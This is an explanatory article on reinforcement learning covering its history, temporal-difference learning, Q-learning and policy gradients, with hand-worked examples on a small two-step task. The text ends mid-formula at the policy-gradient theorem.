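# Reinforcement learning and the link between an agent's actions and their long-term outcomes

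## What supervised, online and reinforcement learning each learn from

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning, the study of programs that improve from data. An RL program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Two other kinds of learning are closely related. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that each include the correct answer, such as scanned letters paired with the characters they represent. In online learning, a program makes a prediction or choice in each of a series of rounds and updates itself before the next. The differences matter for AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps by searching the web, running code or steering a robot, because it often becomes clear only much later how good an agent's early actions were.

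Reinforcement learning (RL) is often considered the natural way to train AI agents. Xu's survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "a natural fit for agentic behavior" because it directly optimises reward over many steps, while other training optimises the prediction of one step. Xu says this lets an agent learn when to gather information, when to act and how to recover from errors. *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (2025), another survey, gives reasons that have less to do with the long term: an agent already perceives and acts in a loop, fast simulators can supply it with practice, and a designer can write a task's goal directly into the reward. Xu also lists obstacles, including late or infrequent rewards, tool calls that make practice expensive, and safety limits on what an agent may try. The delay comes with the strength Xu describes, because a method that learns from long-term results has to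 wait for them.

The claim appeals partly because the term "reinforcement learning" is ambiguous. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), notes that the term covers a problem, the methods that solve it and the field that studies both, and it counts any method well suited to the problem as an RL method. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treats RL as a class of problems rather than a set of techniques. In that sense, RL suits agents almost by definition, because the problem is that of an agent acting over time for reward. To make the claim falsifiable, we need to define RL more narrowly, as learning which actions to take from a reward that scores results without indicating the correct action. Its main competitors are then copying experts and planning with a learned model of the world.

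### Rewards, returns and how far ahead they reach

In an RL problem the agent makes the choices, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent receives the current state, a description of the situation, and takes an action. The environment then supplies a reward, which is a single number, and the next state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and also the calculation of the reward, which defines the task, even if it runs on the same computer as the agent.

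The agent's policy is the rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state and reward for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that matters for the future. In chess, the positions of the pieces are not enough, because the right to castle depends on earlier moves.

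What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and the chapter calls such an agent "myopic". Kaelbling and colleagues say γ can be read as an interest rate, the chance of surviving another step, or a trick to keep an infinite sum finite. A designer can also fix a horizon, the number of steps over which consequences count, and ignore later ones.

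The designer of an RL agent chooses how much its objective counts future rewards, and that choice can change which action is best. Kaelbling and colleagues construct an environment with three routes out of the starting state. Over a horizon of five steps, the first route earns 6 and the others earn nothing. With no end point and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the routes are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. If γ drops to 0.2, the first is best again. The third route is best when the objective is average reward per step.

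A value function estimates the expected return from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions were responsible for a later result.

### Answers, sequences and consequences

Supervised, online and reinforcement learning differ in whether the feedback gives the right answer or only a score, whether data arrive in sequence, and whether the learner's actions change the situations it meets later.

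| Mode | Feedback | Data in sequence? | Do actions change later situations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | The correct answer | Usually no: a fixed collection | No |
| Online learning, full feedback | The correct answer, or the payoff of every option | Yes | No, in the classical model |
| Bandit | A score for the chosen action only | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | A score, often late | Usually | Yes |

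Sutton and Barto regard the kind of feedback as the most important distinction between reinforcement learning and other kinds of learning. Instructive feedback, such as a label that marks an email as spam, is equally informative whatever the program guessed. Evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action taken and doesn't show whether another action would have done better. Barto and Dietterich (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare learning from evaluative feedback to walking about with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The phone shows how strong the signal is where the caller stands, but not where it would be stronger.

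A learner that receives only scores has to explore, which means sometimes trying an action that looks inferior. Barto and Dietterich give a logical reason for this. Someone looking for Adam Smith in a telephone directory recognises the name on sight, but nobody can establish that one option is better than another without examining both.

In ordinary supervised learning, engineers gather the whole data set, train the program on it, and then put it to use with few or no further updates. In online learning, the program keeps updating as data arrive. Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning*, give the example of a spam filter that classifies a message, receives the true label, and adjusts itself before the next message. Researchers usually measure performance by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single fixed model chosen with hindsight. When the learner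 sees the true label each time, online learning is supervised learning done one step at a time. Hoi and colleagues also include harder versions, in which the learner finds out only whether its guess was right.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls the classical model of online learning "stateless", meaning that a choice affects the payoff of its own round but not of later rounds. Standard supervised learning similarly assumes that inputs come from a fixed source that the program's answers do not affect. Both assumptions fail in chess and robot navigation, because each move affects which positions the player or robot will face next.

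The bandit problem lies between online learning and RL. It is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A player faces several levers with unknown average payouts and sees only the payout of the lever just pulled. Hoi and colleagues classify it as online learning with partial feedback, while Kaelbling and colleagues treat it as an RL problem with a single state, and both classifications are correct. Sutton and Barto showed that exploration matters even here, using 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten actions and 1,000 choices each. A program that always took the action with the best average so far received an average reward of about 1 per choice, out of a possible 1.55, and found the best action in only about a third of the problems. A program that made one choice in ten at random usually found the best action, though it never selected it more than 91% of the time. Actions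 in these problems have no delayed consequences, so learning from rewards by trial and error does not by itself connect an action to its long-term outcomes.

Where a language model (a neural network that generates text) falls on this scale depends on what counts as one action. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the older practice of training on preferences as a problem with a horizon of one, in which the model receives a prompt, produces a whole response and gets a score, ending the episode. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) divides a response into tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time, and treats each as an action with a reward only after the last, so the same answer can be one step or several thousand. In both descriptions, nothing outside the model reacts until the answer is complete. When a model works as an agent over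 many turns, its environment can change between actions, as when a web page loads or a program fails, and the model observes only part of the situation it has changed.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) groups online learning and RL together because together they add exploration, hostile environments and planning to what ordinary batch training covers. The word "online" also has at least two other senses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls RL an online method because it generates its own data during training. Engineers also call a system online if it keeps updating after its release. A language model that learns by RL in the laboratory and is released with frozen weights is online only in the first of these two senses. RL from stored records, which Xu recommends where live practice is too expensive or dangerous,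 is online in neither.

### Why a reward is not a label

Barto and Dietterich ask whether a clever restatement could remove the difference between supervised learning and RL. An engineer can easily turn a supervised task into an RL task by defining a reward that rises as the loss, the measure of the task's errors, falls. Barto and Dietterich see little reason to do this, because the resulting task is harder than the original.

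The reverse does not hold in general. A supervised learner has to reproduce a function over all the inputs it is likely to meet, while an RL learner has to find the action with the highest reward. The RL learner also has no fixed source of data, because its choices determine what it sees. In tasks with many steps, the agent has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. For example, a car trained only to copy a good driver may drift to the edge of the road and have no example of what to do there.

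Supervised learning can still handle much of the learning inside an RL system. A program can fit a function to the rewards it has seen and search for that function's peak. Barto and Dietterich point out that the fit may be poor almost everywhere, as long as the peak is in the right place. A program can also learn how the environment responds to each action, because every step it takes yields a labelled example. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about where to draw the lines between these kinds of learning, and that modern algorithms blur them. Supervised learning does not solve the problems of which actions to try and what to conclude about an early action from a late score.

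### The two-step task

A task small enough to solve by hand shows where the learners part. It begins in a state called START, with two actions. QUICK pays 1 and ends the episode. PREPARE pays 0 and leads to a second state, READY. There the agent can choose FINISH, which pays 5, or STOP, which pays 0, and either choice ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 the returns from START are:

| Choices | Rewards | Return |
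|---|---|---|
| QUICK | 1 | 1 |
| PREPARE, then FINISH | 0, 5 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| PREPARE, then STOP | 0, 0 | 0 |

The better first action pays nothing at first.

In imitation learning, a program learns its policy from records of what people did. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the recorded action in each state. If 80 people in 100 chose QUICK and the other 20 chose PREPARE and then FINISH, a program that copies these proportions earns on average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 1.7. If it always takes the most common action, it earns 1. A million more records of the same kind would only make the estimate of 80% more precise.

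*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games, concludes that a supervised learner cannot do better than its teacher. That is too strong, because the learner's performance also depends on which examples it gets. If an engineer deletes every record that earned less than 5, the copier learns PREPARE and FINISH and scores a perfect 4.5, well above the average person it learned from. By using the outcome to choose the examples, the engineer has in effect introduced a reward. If most people had prepared in the first place, the copier would have needed no reward.

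A learner that judges each action only by the reward that immediately follows settles on QUICK, because at START QUICK yields 1 and PREPARE yields 0. Exploration does not help, because when the learner tries PREPARE and then FINISH, it credits the entire reward of 5 to FINISH and its estimate for PREPARE stays at 0. A stateless online learner that saw the payoffs of both actions at START would also choose QUICK, and would have no regret for that single round. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise separates RL from the greedy pursuit of the next reward, defining RL as "the study of learning under delayed consequences".

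The stateless learner can get around this by treating each complete plan as one action. It then faces a bandit problem with three arms, whose rewards are 1, 4.5 and 0, and it will find the second. But twenty successive choices between two actions make more than a million plans, and a plain bandit learner has to test each one separately. An RL method that works with states can learn the value of READY once and apply it to every route that leads there.

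A prediction model learns what will happen after each action. It can predict everything that happens in this task, including that PREPARE leads to READY and that FINISH then gives a reward of 5. But it has no policy on its own, so a separate procedure, called a planner, has to compare 1 with 0.9 × 5 and choose the action with the larger value.

An RL agent can learn without such a model. It can start by choosing at random in both states, recording the return of each attempt, and averaging the returns separately for each first action. QUICK averages 1. PREPARE averages 0.9 × 2.5, or 2.25, because the agent chooses STOP in half the attempts that reach READY. This difference is already enough to shift the policy towards PREPARE. Meanwhile, the agent learns that at READY, FINISH gives a reward of 5 and STOP gives nothing. As it stops choosing STOP, the average for PREPARE rises to 4.5.

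This can go wrong in several ways. If the agent tries QUICK first, receives 1 and from then on always takes the action with the best record, it never discovers READY. If its early policy picks FINISH less than about 22% of the time, PREPARE is worth less than 1 under that policy, and the agent will at first learn to avoid it. If the designer sets γ below 0.2, the delayed reward of 5 counts for less than the immediate reward of 1, and QUICK becomes the correct choice. Credit assignment can also be harder than it is here, where a single step separates PREPARE from its reward. In chess, one result arrives after dozens of moves, and a player may win despite making several bad ones. Kaelbling and colleagues call credit assignment the biggest problem facing an RL agent.

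## 1948 to 1988: assigning credit for a result that comes late

Reinforcement learning began as a theory of animal behaviour. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the law of effect: an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Andrew Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges* (2019), calls this the basic principle of reinforcement learning. But Thorndike's law covers only responses "accompanied or closely followed by" their effects, which leaves out actions whose effects come much later.

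In a 1948 report, Alan Turing outlined a machine that would learn from pleasure and pain. Whenever it reached a configuration with no settled action, it would choose one at random and record the choice tentatively. A pain signal would cancel all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal would make them all permanent. In the two-step task, if only the reward of 5 counted as pleasure, the machine could learn PREPARE and FINISH together, because both choices would still be tentative when the reward came. In a longer task, it would also make permanent every useless choice along the way. Turing did little to develop the design. In 1954, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated reinforcement learning in a neural network on a digital computer, and Marvin Minsky described an analogue version in his doctoral thesis.

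### Errors and evaluations

After these beginnings, researchers largely stopped studying learning by trial and error. Barto noticed this in the late 1970s, while working on a project to assess the physiologist Harry Klopf's theory that individual neurons seek something like pleasure. Barto's group, which Richard Sutton joined as a graduate student, searched earlier research for the same idea and found that many people who thought they were studying trial and error were studying error correction.

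Farley and Clark's 1954 network learned from reward, but near the end of their paper they turned to classifying patterns, which doesn't require reinforcement learning, and their second paper dealt only with that. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff compared their learning rule to a boss who seeks a better worker "by trial and error experimentation", but the rule measured and reduced the gap between the program's output and a known correct answer. Widrow and other colleagues studied trial and error in 1973, under the name "learning with a critic", but this remained an isolated attempt. Barto's 2019 account relies on a small number of papers, and Barto had spent a career on the approach that others neglected, but Widrow and Hoff's description plainly doesn't match their algorithm.

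Unlike an evaluation, or score, an error includes a direction. A blindfolded darts player who hears "ten centimetres too far left" can correct the next throw, but "ten centimetres off" gives only the distance. In *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, Barto (1995) notes that a neural network's score does not show how to change its output, even when the score is the size of an error.

Supplying an evaluation takes less knowledge than supplying an error, which requires knowing the right answer. A reward can depend entirely on consequences, so supplying one requires knowing neither the right action nor the action the learner took. In Barto's example, an observer can judge a bodily movement without knowing the nerve signals that produced it. Rewards can therefore be used in tasks where nobody can specify the correct action at each step. Because rewards can depend on consequences, a single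 reward may also reflect everything the learner has done so far.

### Minsky's problem and Samuel's checkers program

Minsky named this difficulty the credit-assignment problem in 1961. In Minsky's example, winning a game of chess might involve a million internal decisions, and giving each one a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions are largely independent. As an example of how this can fail, Minsky cited a program by Richard Friedberg that was designed to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after each success made every instruction more likely to appear in the same place again. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that function together rather than to single instructions.

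Minsky's main remedy was to divide a task into subgoals, reward the program for reaching each one, and train it on gradually harder problems. However, someone has to choose the subgoals. Minsky also sketched a device that would learn which signals usually come before a reward and then treat those signals as rewards. The machine could then reward itself partway through a task, but Minsky warned that its values might drift away from anything useful.

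Arthur Samuel had already built something similar into a program that played checkers (draughts), described in a 1959 paper. The program scored a board position by adding up weighted features, including how many more pieces it had than its opponent. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead and scored the positions at the end of each line of play. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the highest-scoring move and its opponent the lowest-scoring one. This gave the current position a second, "backed-up" score based on what was likely to follow.

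The program learned from the difference between the two scores. If a position scored 2 directly but 5 after a search, the program adjusted its weights to bring the direct score closer to 5. Samuel, as quoted by Barto, wanted to make the current score "look like that calculated for the terminal board positions" of the most likely line of play. "Terminal" means the end of the search, usually well before the end of the game. The program could therefore learn at every move instead of waiting for a win or a loss.

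Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, points out a serious weakness in Samuel's method, which made scores agree with later scores but never with the actual result of the game. A program that gave every position the same score would meet this requirement perfectly, yet its scores would be useless for choosing moves. Samuel tried to prevent this by fixing the weight on the piece advantage, but the adjustable weights could still cancel it out. The program sometimes got worse as it played against itself, and Samuel found that setting its largest weight back to zero helped it recover. Sutton suspects that the reset moved the program away from scoring rules that had little to do with winning, though Samuel had a different explanation. The program eventually played better than Samuel, but not as well as expert players.

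### Balancing a pole with an actor and a critic

In 1968 Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers published work on a task with almost no feedback. A cart with an upright pole hinged to it runs along a short track. At each step the program, which has no model of the physics, pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. In the version that Barto's group later used, the reward is 0 at every step until the pole tips too far or the cart reaches the end of the track. The reward is then −1, but the push that caused the failure may have come long before.

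Michie and Chambers divided the possible positions and speeds of the cart and pole into "boxes". For each box, their program kept whichever push had delayed failure longer. Politis and Licata (1983), in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*, note that this program learned only when the pole fell, so it learned more slowly as it improved.

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems*, kept the boxes but split the learning between two components, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the push. It stores a number for each box, positive for a push to the right and negative for a push to the left, and adds random noise so that it sometimes tries the other direction. The critic learns to predict the penalties that will follow from each box, giving less weight to distant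 ones.

After every push, the critic calculates a new signal:

signal = reward + γ × (prediction for the new box) − (prediction for the old box)

Suppose the critic predicts −0.2 for one box and −0.7 for another in which the pole leans further. If a push moves the system from the first box to the second, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore, the signal is 0 − 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.5. The actor becomes less likely to push that way in the first box, even though the pole is still standing. A push that moves the system from the second box to the first produces a signal of +0.5, even though the reward in this task is never positive. When the pole falls from a box with a prediction of −0.9, the signal is only −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, because most of the blame has already been assigned to earlier pushes.

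The critic uses the same signal to correct its own predictions. Both components keep a fading memory of recent boxes, and the actor's memory includes the pushes it made there, so one signal can adjust several earlier choices. Barto's 1995 chapter explains the two roles using Paul Werbos's terms "tactical" and "strategic". The actor's learning is tactical because it responds only to the next signal. Since that signal contains a forecast of later outcomes, the actor's learning also advances a strategic, long-term objective without the actor looking ahead.

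The actor-critic learned much faster than the earlier method. Michie and Chambers's program had balanced the pole for 72,000 steps, but only after 600 trials. According to Politis and Licata, when Barto's group simulated this program's rule, it averaged about 4,000 steps after roughly 100 trials. The actor-critic passed 60,000 steps within 100 trials.

Two later results make the success look more dependent on the set-up. Politis and Licata found an error in the Massachusetts group's program. When they corrected it, the pole hit its limits within a single time step, so the controller could learn nothing. They solved this by lengthening the pole from 0.25 metres to 10 metres. In a typical run, their own version kept the pole up for over 10,000 steps on the 28th trial, when they stopped it. Their result supports the method but doesn't exactly reproduce the original experiment. Charles Anderson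 later replaced the ready-made boxes with neural networks that had to learn for themselves how to divide up the situations. Learning then took about 8,000 trials on average, compared with about 70 for the original, which suggests that the boxes had supplied a good part of the solution.

### Temporal-difference learning

In 1988 Sutton separated the critic's rule from the rest of the pole-balancer and studied it as a method of prediction, which he called temporal-difference (TD) learning. His introductory example is a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If Monday's forecast is 50% and Tuesday's is 75%, a conventional learner waits until Saturday to judge Monday's forecast, while a TD learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's is available.

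The rule follows from the definition of the return, G. Everything after the first reward contains a factor of γ, so

G = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …)

The expression in brackets is the return from the next state. A correct prediction V(s) of the return from state s must therefore equal the average of r + γV(s′), where r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. Barto's chapter adds the converse, that predictions that meet this condition at every step must be correct.

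Richard Bellman had used this relation in the 1950s in dynamic programming, a method of calculating the best decisions backwards from the end of a task. Dynamic programming requires the probability of every possible next state. A TD learner replaces those averages with the one reward and the one next state that it has just observed, as Barto, Sutton and Watkins explain in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks* (1989). It then moves its old prediction part of the way towards the new one:

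V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "becomes". The part in square brackets is the TD error, the same quantity as the critic's signal in the pole-balancer, and α (alpha), the step size, is the fraction of that error the learner corrects at each update. The value after an episode ends is always 0.

In bootstrapping, a program improves its predictions by using its other predictions. Both the earlier and later predictions may be wrong, but the later one tends to be more accurate because it includes a reward that has actually arrived. Barto compares the process to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". The actual rewards also provide the fixed point that Samuel's program lacked.

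In the two-step task, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses PREPARE and then FINISH, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and the values of START and READY both initially 0. In the first episode, PREPARE gives no reward and leads to READY, whose value is still 0, so the value of START stays at 0. FINISH then gives a reward of 5, and the value of READY rises to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. In the second episode, START rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 2.5 = 1.125, and READY rises to 3.75. The last column of the table shows what happens if the agent instead waits until the episode ends and then moves the value of START halfway towards the full return of 4.5.

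| After episode | READY | START, TD learning | START, full return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 1.125 | 3.375 |
| 3 | 4.375 | 2.25 | 3.94 |
| 4 | 4.69 | 3.09 | 4.22 |

With TD learning, the effect of a reward moves back one step per episode. If a task took fifty steps and gave a reward only at the end, the estimated value of the starting state wouldn't change until the fiftieth episode. A method that waits for the full return changes that estimate in the first episode.

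A learner that waits for the final outcome has to store the whole episode and make all its corrections at the end. A more important drawback is that luck can mislead it, though luck plays no part in the example above. Sutton describes a game in which a player reaches a new position, moves on to a position that loses 90% of the time, and then happens to win. A learner that uses the full return concludes that the new position is a winning one. A TD learner compares the new position with the bad one that followed and rates it as bad, which is correct because the win came from what happened afterwards.

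Eligibility traces are a compromise between the two methods. When the learner visits a state, it sets that state's trace to 1, and at every later step it multiplies the trace by γλ, where λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1. Each TD error then adjusts the values of all the states visited so far, in proportion to their traces. In the first episode above, FINISH produces an error of 5 when READY has a trace of 1 and START has a trace of 0.9λ. With λ = 0.5, START's value rises by 0.5 × 0.45 × 5 = 1.125. With λ = 0 it doesn't change, as in the one-step rule, and with λ = 1 it rises by 2.25, the same as with the full return.

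Sutton compared different values of λ on a random walk along five positions. The walk starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability until it leaves at one end. The program has to predict the chance of leaving on the right. Sutton made 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the program went through a set repeatedly until its predictions settled, the error was smallest with λ = 0 and largest with λ = 1. When it saw each set only once, a λ of about 0.3 was best, because with λ = 0 the result of a walk is slow to affect predictions for earlier positions. The error was still largest with λ = 1, the full-return method, which had fitted the ten walks as closely as possible, including their chance variations. Sutton also proved that in tasks of this kind the average predictions of one-step TD learning converge to the correct ones if α is small enough, the first such proof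 for any TD method.

TD learning can produce wrong estimates when the state leaves out something important. In Sutton's game, suppose that a player who reaches the bad position through the new one always wins. One-step TD learning still bases its estimate of the new position on the bad one's poor average record, while learning from the full return gives the right value. Agents that observe only part of their situation can run into this problem.

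### From predicting to choosing

The values in the table describe an agent that always chooses PREPARE and FINISH, so they contain no information about QUICK. Barto, Sutton and Watkins note that when the policy is fixed, TD learning is purely a prediction method, and that it can predict things other than reward, such as which word a speaker is saying before the word is finished. In a 2019 article, Barto classes the simplest TD algorithms as unusual forms of supervised learning, because they correct errors using a target that includes the program's own later predictions. In the pole-balancer, therefore, the component that handles the delay learns by error correction, and only the actor learns by trial and error.

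The two have to work together before a delayed reward can change behaviour. Suppose an agent in the two-step task chooses at random in both states until the critic's values settle. READY is then worth 2.5, and START is worth 1.625, halfway between the earlier averages for QUICK and PREPARE. The TD errors for the two first actions are:

QUICK: 1 + 0 − 1.625 = −0.625

PREPARE: 0 + 0.9 × 2.5 − 1.625 = +0.625

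The actor makes PREPARE more likely as soon as the agent reaches READY, before any reward has arrived. An actor is one way to turn values into choices. Q-learning instead estimates a separate value for each action, and policy-gradient methods can adjust a policy using returns alone.

Learning to act also makes the prediction problem harder. READY's value is 2.5 only while the agent chooses at random. As the actor comes to prefer FINISH, the true value rises towards 5, so the critic has to estimate a value that is still changing. Sutton's proof assumes that the process generating the data stays the same, so it doesn't apply to a critic whose actor is still learning.

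## 1989 to 2017: changing the policy with action values and policy gradients

The pole-balancer used an actor to turn forecasts of reward into choices. Between 1989 and 1992, researchers developed two other ways for a late reward to change behaviour, and most later RL algorithms use one or both. In Q-learning, the agent estimates the long-term return for every action in every state, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In REINFORCE, the agent adjusts its policy directly, making the actions it took more likely in proportion to the return that followed.

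### Q-learning

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in a 1989 doctoral thesis called *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. The quantity Q*(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and makes the best possible choices afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s, a) = average of [r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

"Max" means the highest value among the actions a′ available in s′. The average accounts for randomness in how the environment responds. In the two-step task, PREPARE is worth 4.5 and QUICK is worth 1.

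Sutton and Barto point out that an agent that knew these values could act optimally without planning. It would only have to compare 4.5 with 1, and wouldn't need to know that PREPARE leads to READY. Choosing the action with the highest value is correct over the long term because that value already includes the later rewards.

The agent doesn't know Q* at first, so it starts with guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

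Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

This differs from TD learning only in its target, which uses the value of the best action in the next state instead of that state's value under the current policy. Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all values start at 0. In each round the agent makes two attempts, one with QUICK and one with PREPARE and then FINISH.

| After round | QUICK | FINISH | PREPARE |
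|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 4.375 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 4.69 | 3.09 |

PREPARE overtakes QUICK in the second round. As in ordinary TD learning, the reward moves back only one step per round.

Now suppose the agent had chosen STOP after PREPARE in the second round and earned nothing. The value of PREPARE would still rise to 1.125, because the update uses the highest action value at READY, which is that of FINISH, whatever the agent does next. If an agent rarely picked FINISH and averaged its returns, it would rank PREPARE below QUICK. With Q-learning, its value for PREPARE would still climb towards 4.5.

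Researchers call this off-policy learning because the agent learns about one policy while following another. The agent can therefore experiment, or learn from old records, without poor choices lowering its estimates for good ones.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to Q* with probability 1 under certain conditions. The environment must be a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards. The agent must store a separate estimate for each action in each state, and it must try each of those actions infinitely often. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that an estimate can recover from any bad start, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that the effects of chance die away. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets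 both conditions.

The proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size from one step of the agent's experience, and the newest card is on top of the deck. To take an action, the player searches down the deck for a card with the current state and that action, then tosses a biased coin whose chance of heads is the step size on the card. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state on the card and continues with only the older cards below it. On tails, the player keeps searching. If the player reaches the bottom of the deck, they receive the agent's initial guess and the game ends.

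Watkins and Dayan showed that the agent's current estimates are exactly the best returns possible in this game, which is constructed from the agent's own records. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and probabilities approach those of the real environment, so its best returns, and therefore the agent's estimates, approach Q*. The agent learns these values without building a model.

Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that requiring endless trials of every action may seem strong, but say that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. The theorem describes the limit and doesn't specify the number of trials needed. It also doesn't cover most practical systems, which have too many states for a table and use a neural network or another approximation instead. Correcting one estimate then changes others, and Watkins's thesis had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge in such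 cases. The Markov assumption is a further restriction, and a page on Q-learning from Royal Holloway, University of London, suggests that researchers have perhaps not examined it enough.

The "max" in the rule tends to make values too high, because the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be an overestimate. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent can end the episode for a reward of 0 or move to a second state, where every action gives an average reward of −0.1 with large random variation. A few of those actions look good by chance, and the rule uses the highest estimate to value the move to that state. The Q-learning agent therefore initially developed a strong preference for moving there, even though ending the episode was better on average. Double Q-learning almost eliminated this problem by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to pick the best action and the other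 to value it.

An agent that learns about the best policy can also earn less reward while it is still experimenting. Sutton and Barto describe a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and stepping off a cliff gives −100. Their agents chose a random action one time in ten. The Q-learning agent learned the shortest path, along the cliff edge, and sometimes fell off. An agent using Sarsa, a variant that updates towards the value of the action it actually takes next, learned a longer, safer path and earned more reward during training.

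### Adjusting the policy directly

When an agent sees only part of its situation, the best policy is sometimes to choose actions at random with particular probabilities. An agent that always prefers the highest-valued action cannot learn such a policy. Sutton and Barto describe a corridor with three squares that look identical to the agent. Choosing "right" moves the agent towards the exit and "left" moves it away, except in the middle square, where the two actions are reversed. An agent that chooses "right" 95% of the time takes more than 44 steps on average to reach the exit, and one that chooses "left" 95% of the time takes more than 82. An agent that chooses "right" 59% of the time takes about 11.6 steps.

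*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) described a family of methods called REINFORCE that adjust such probabilities directly. Let θ (theta) be all the adjustable numbers in the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and let J be the average return. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to θ raises that quantity fastest. The agent has to estimate ∇J from its own attempts.

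The average return is the sum, over every possible episode, of the episode's probability P times its return G. (To keep the formulas short, the derivation leaves out discounting.) By a rule of calculus, ∇P = P × ∇log P, so

∇J = average of [G × ∇log P]

The probability of an episode is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability for each action, π(a|s), and the environment's probability for each next state and reward. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their gradients are 0 and they disappear:

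∇J = average of [G × the sum of ∇log π(a|s) over all steps]

For this reason the agent needs no model of the environment. It has to know how its own probabilities depend on θ, and it obtains the averages by acting and seeing what happens. One more simplification is possible. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, and the terms that pair an action with earlier rewards average to 0. The agent can therefore multiply each action's term by the later return only, the sum of the rewards that follow that action:

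∇J = average of [the sum of ∇log π(a|s) × later return]

Discounting also multiplies each term by γ once for every step since the start, so the first action's term stays the same. In Williams's version for episodes of several steps, a single reward arrives at the end and multiplies the term for every step, so all the actions in an episode share the same score.

### One update by hand

Suppose that the policy at START stores a number called a preference for each action and turns the preferences into probabilities with the softmax formula:

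probability of PREPARE = e^(preference for PREPARE) / [e^(preference for PREPARE) + e^(preference for QUICK)]

With both preferences at 0, each action has a probability of 0.5. The agent chooses PREPARE and then FINISH, for a return of 4.5. For a softmax policy, the gradient of log π with respect to each preference is 1 − π for the action taken and −π for the other action, so it is +0.5 for PREPARE and −0.5 for QUICK. With a step size of 0.1, the preference for PREPARE rises by 0.1 × 4.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the preference for QUICK falls by the same amount. The probability of PREPARE rises from 0.50 to 1/(1 + e^(−0.45)), or about 0.61.

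After a single attempt, the agent has changed how it makes its first choice, although that choice brought no immediate reward. If it had chosen QUICK and received a return of 1, however, it would have reinforced that choice too, raising the probability of QUICK to about 0.52. The agent comes to favor PREPARE in the long run because the updates that reinforce it are larger on average, but the update from any one attempt may favor the worse choice.

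### The policy-gradient theorem

A change of policy has two effects. It changes what the agent does in each state, and it changes which states the agent reaches. The second effect depends on how the environment works, so it might seem that an agent needs a model to calculate it. In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that it doesn't. Their policy-gradient theorem is

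∇J = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

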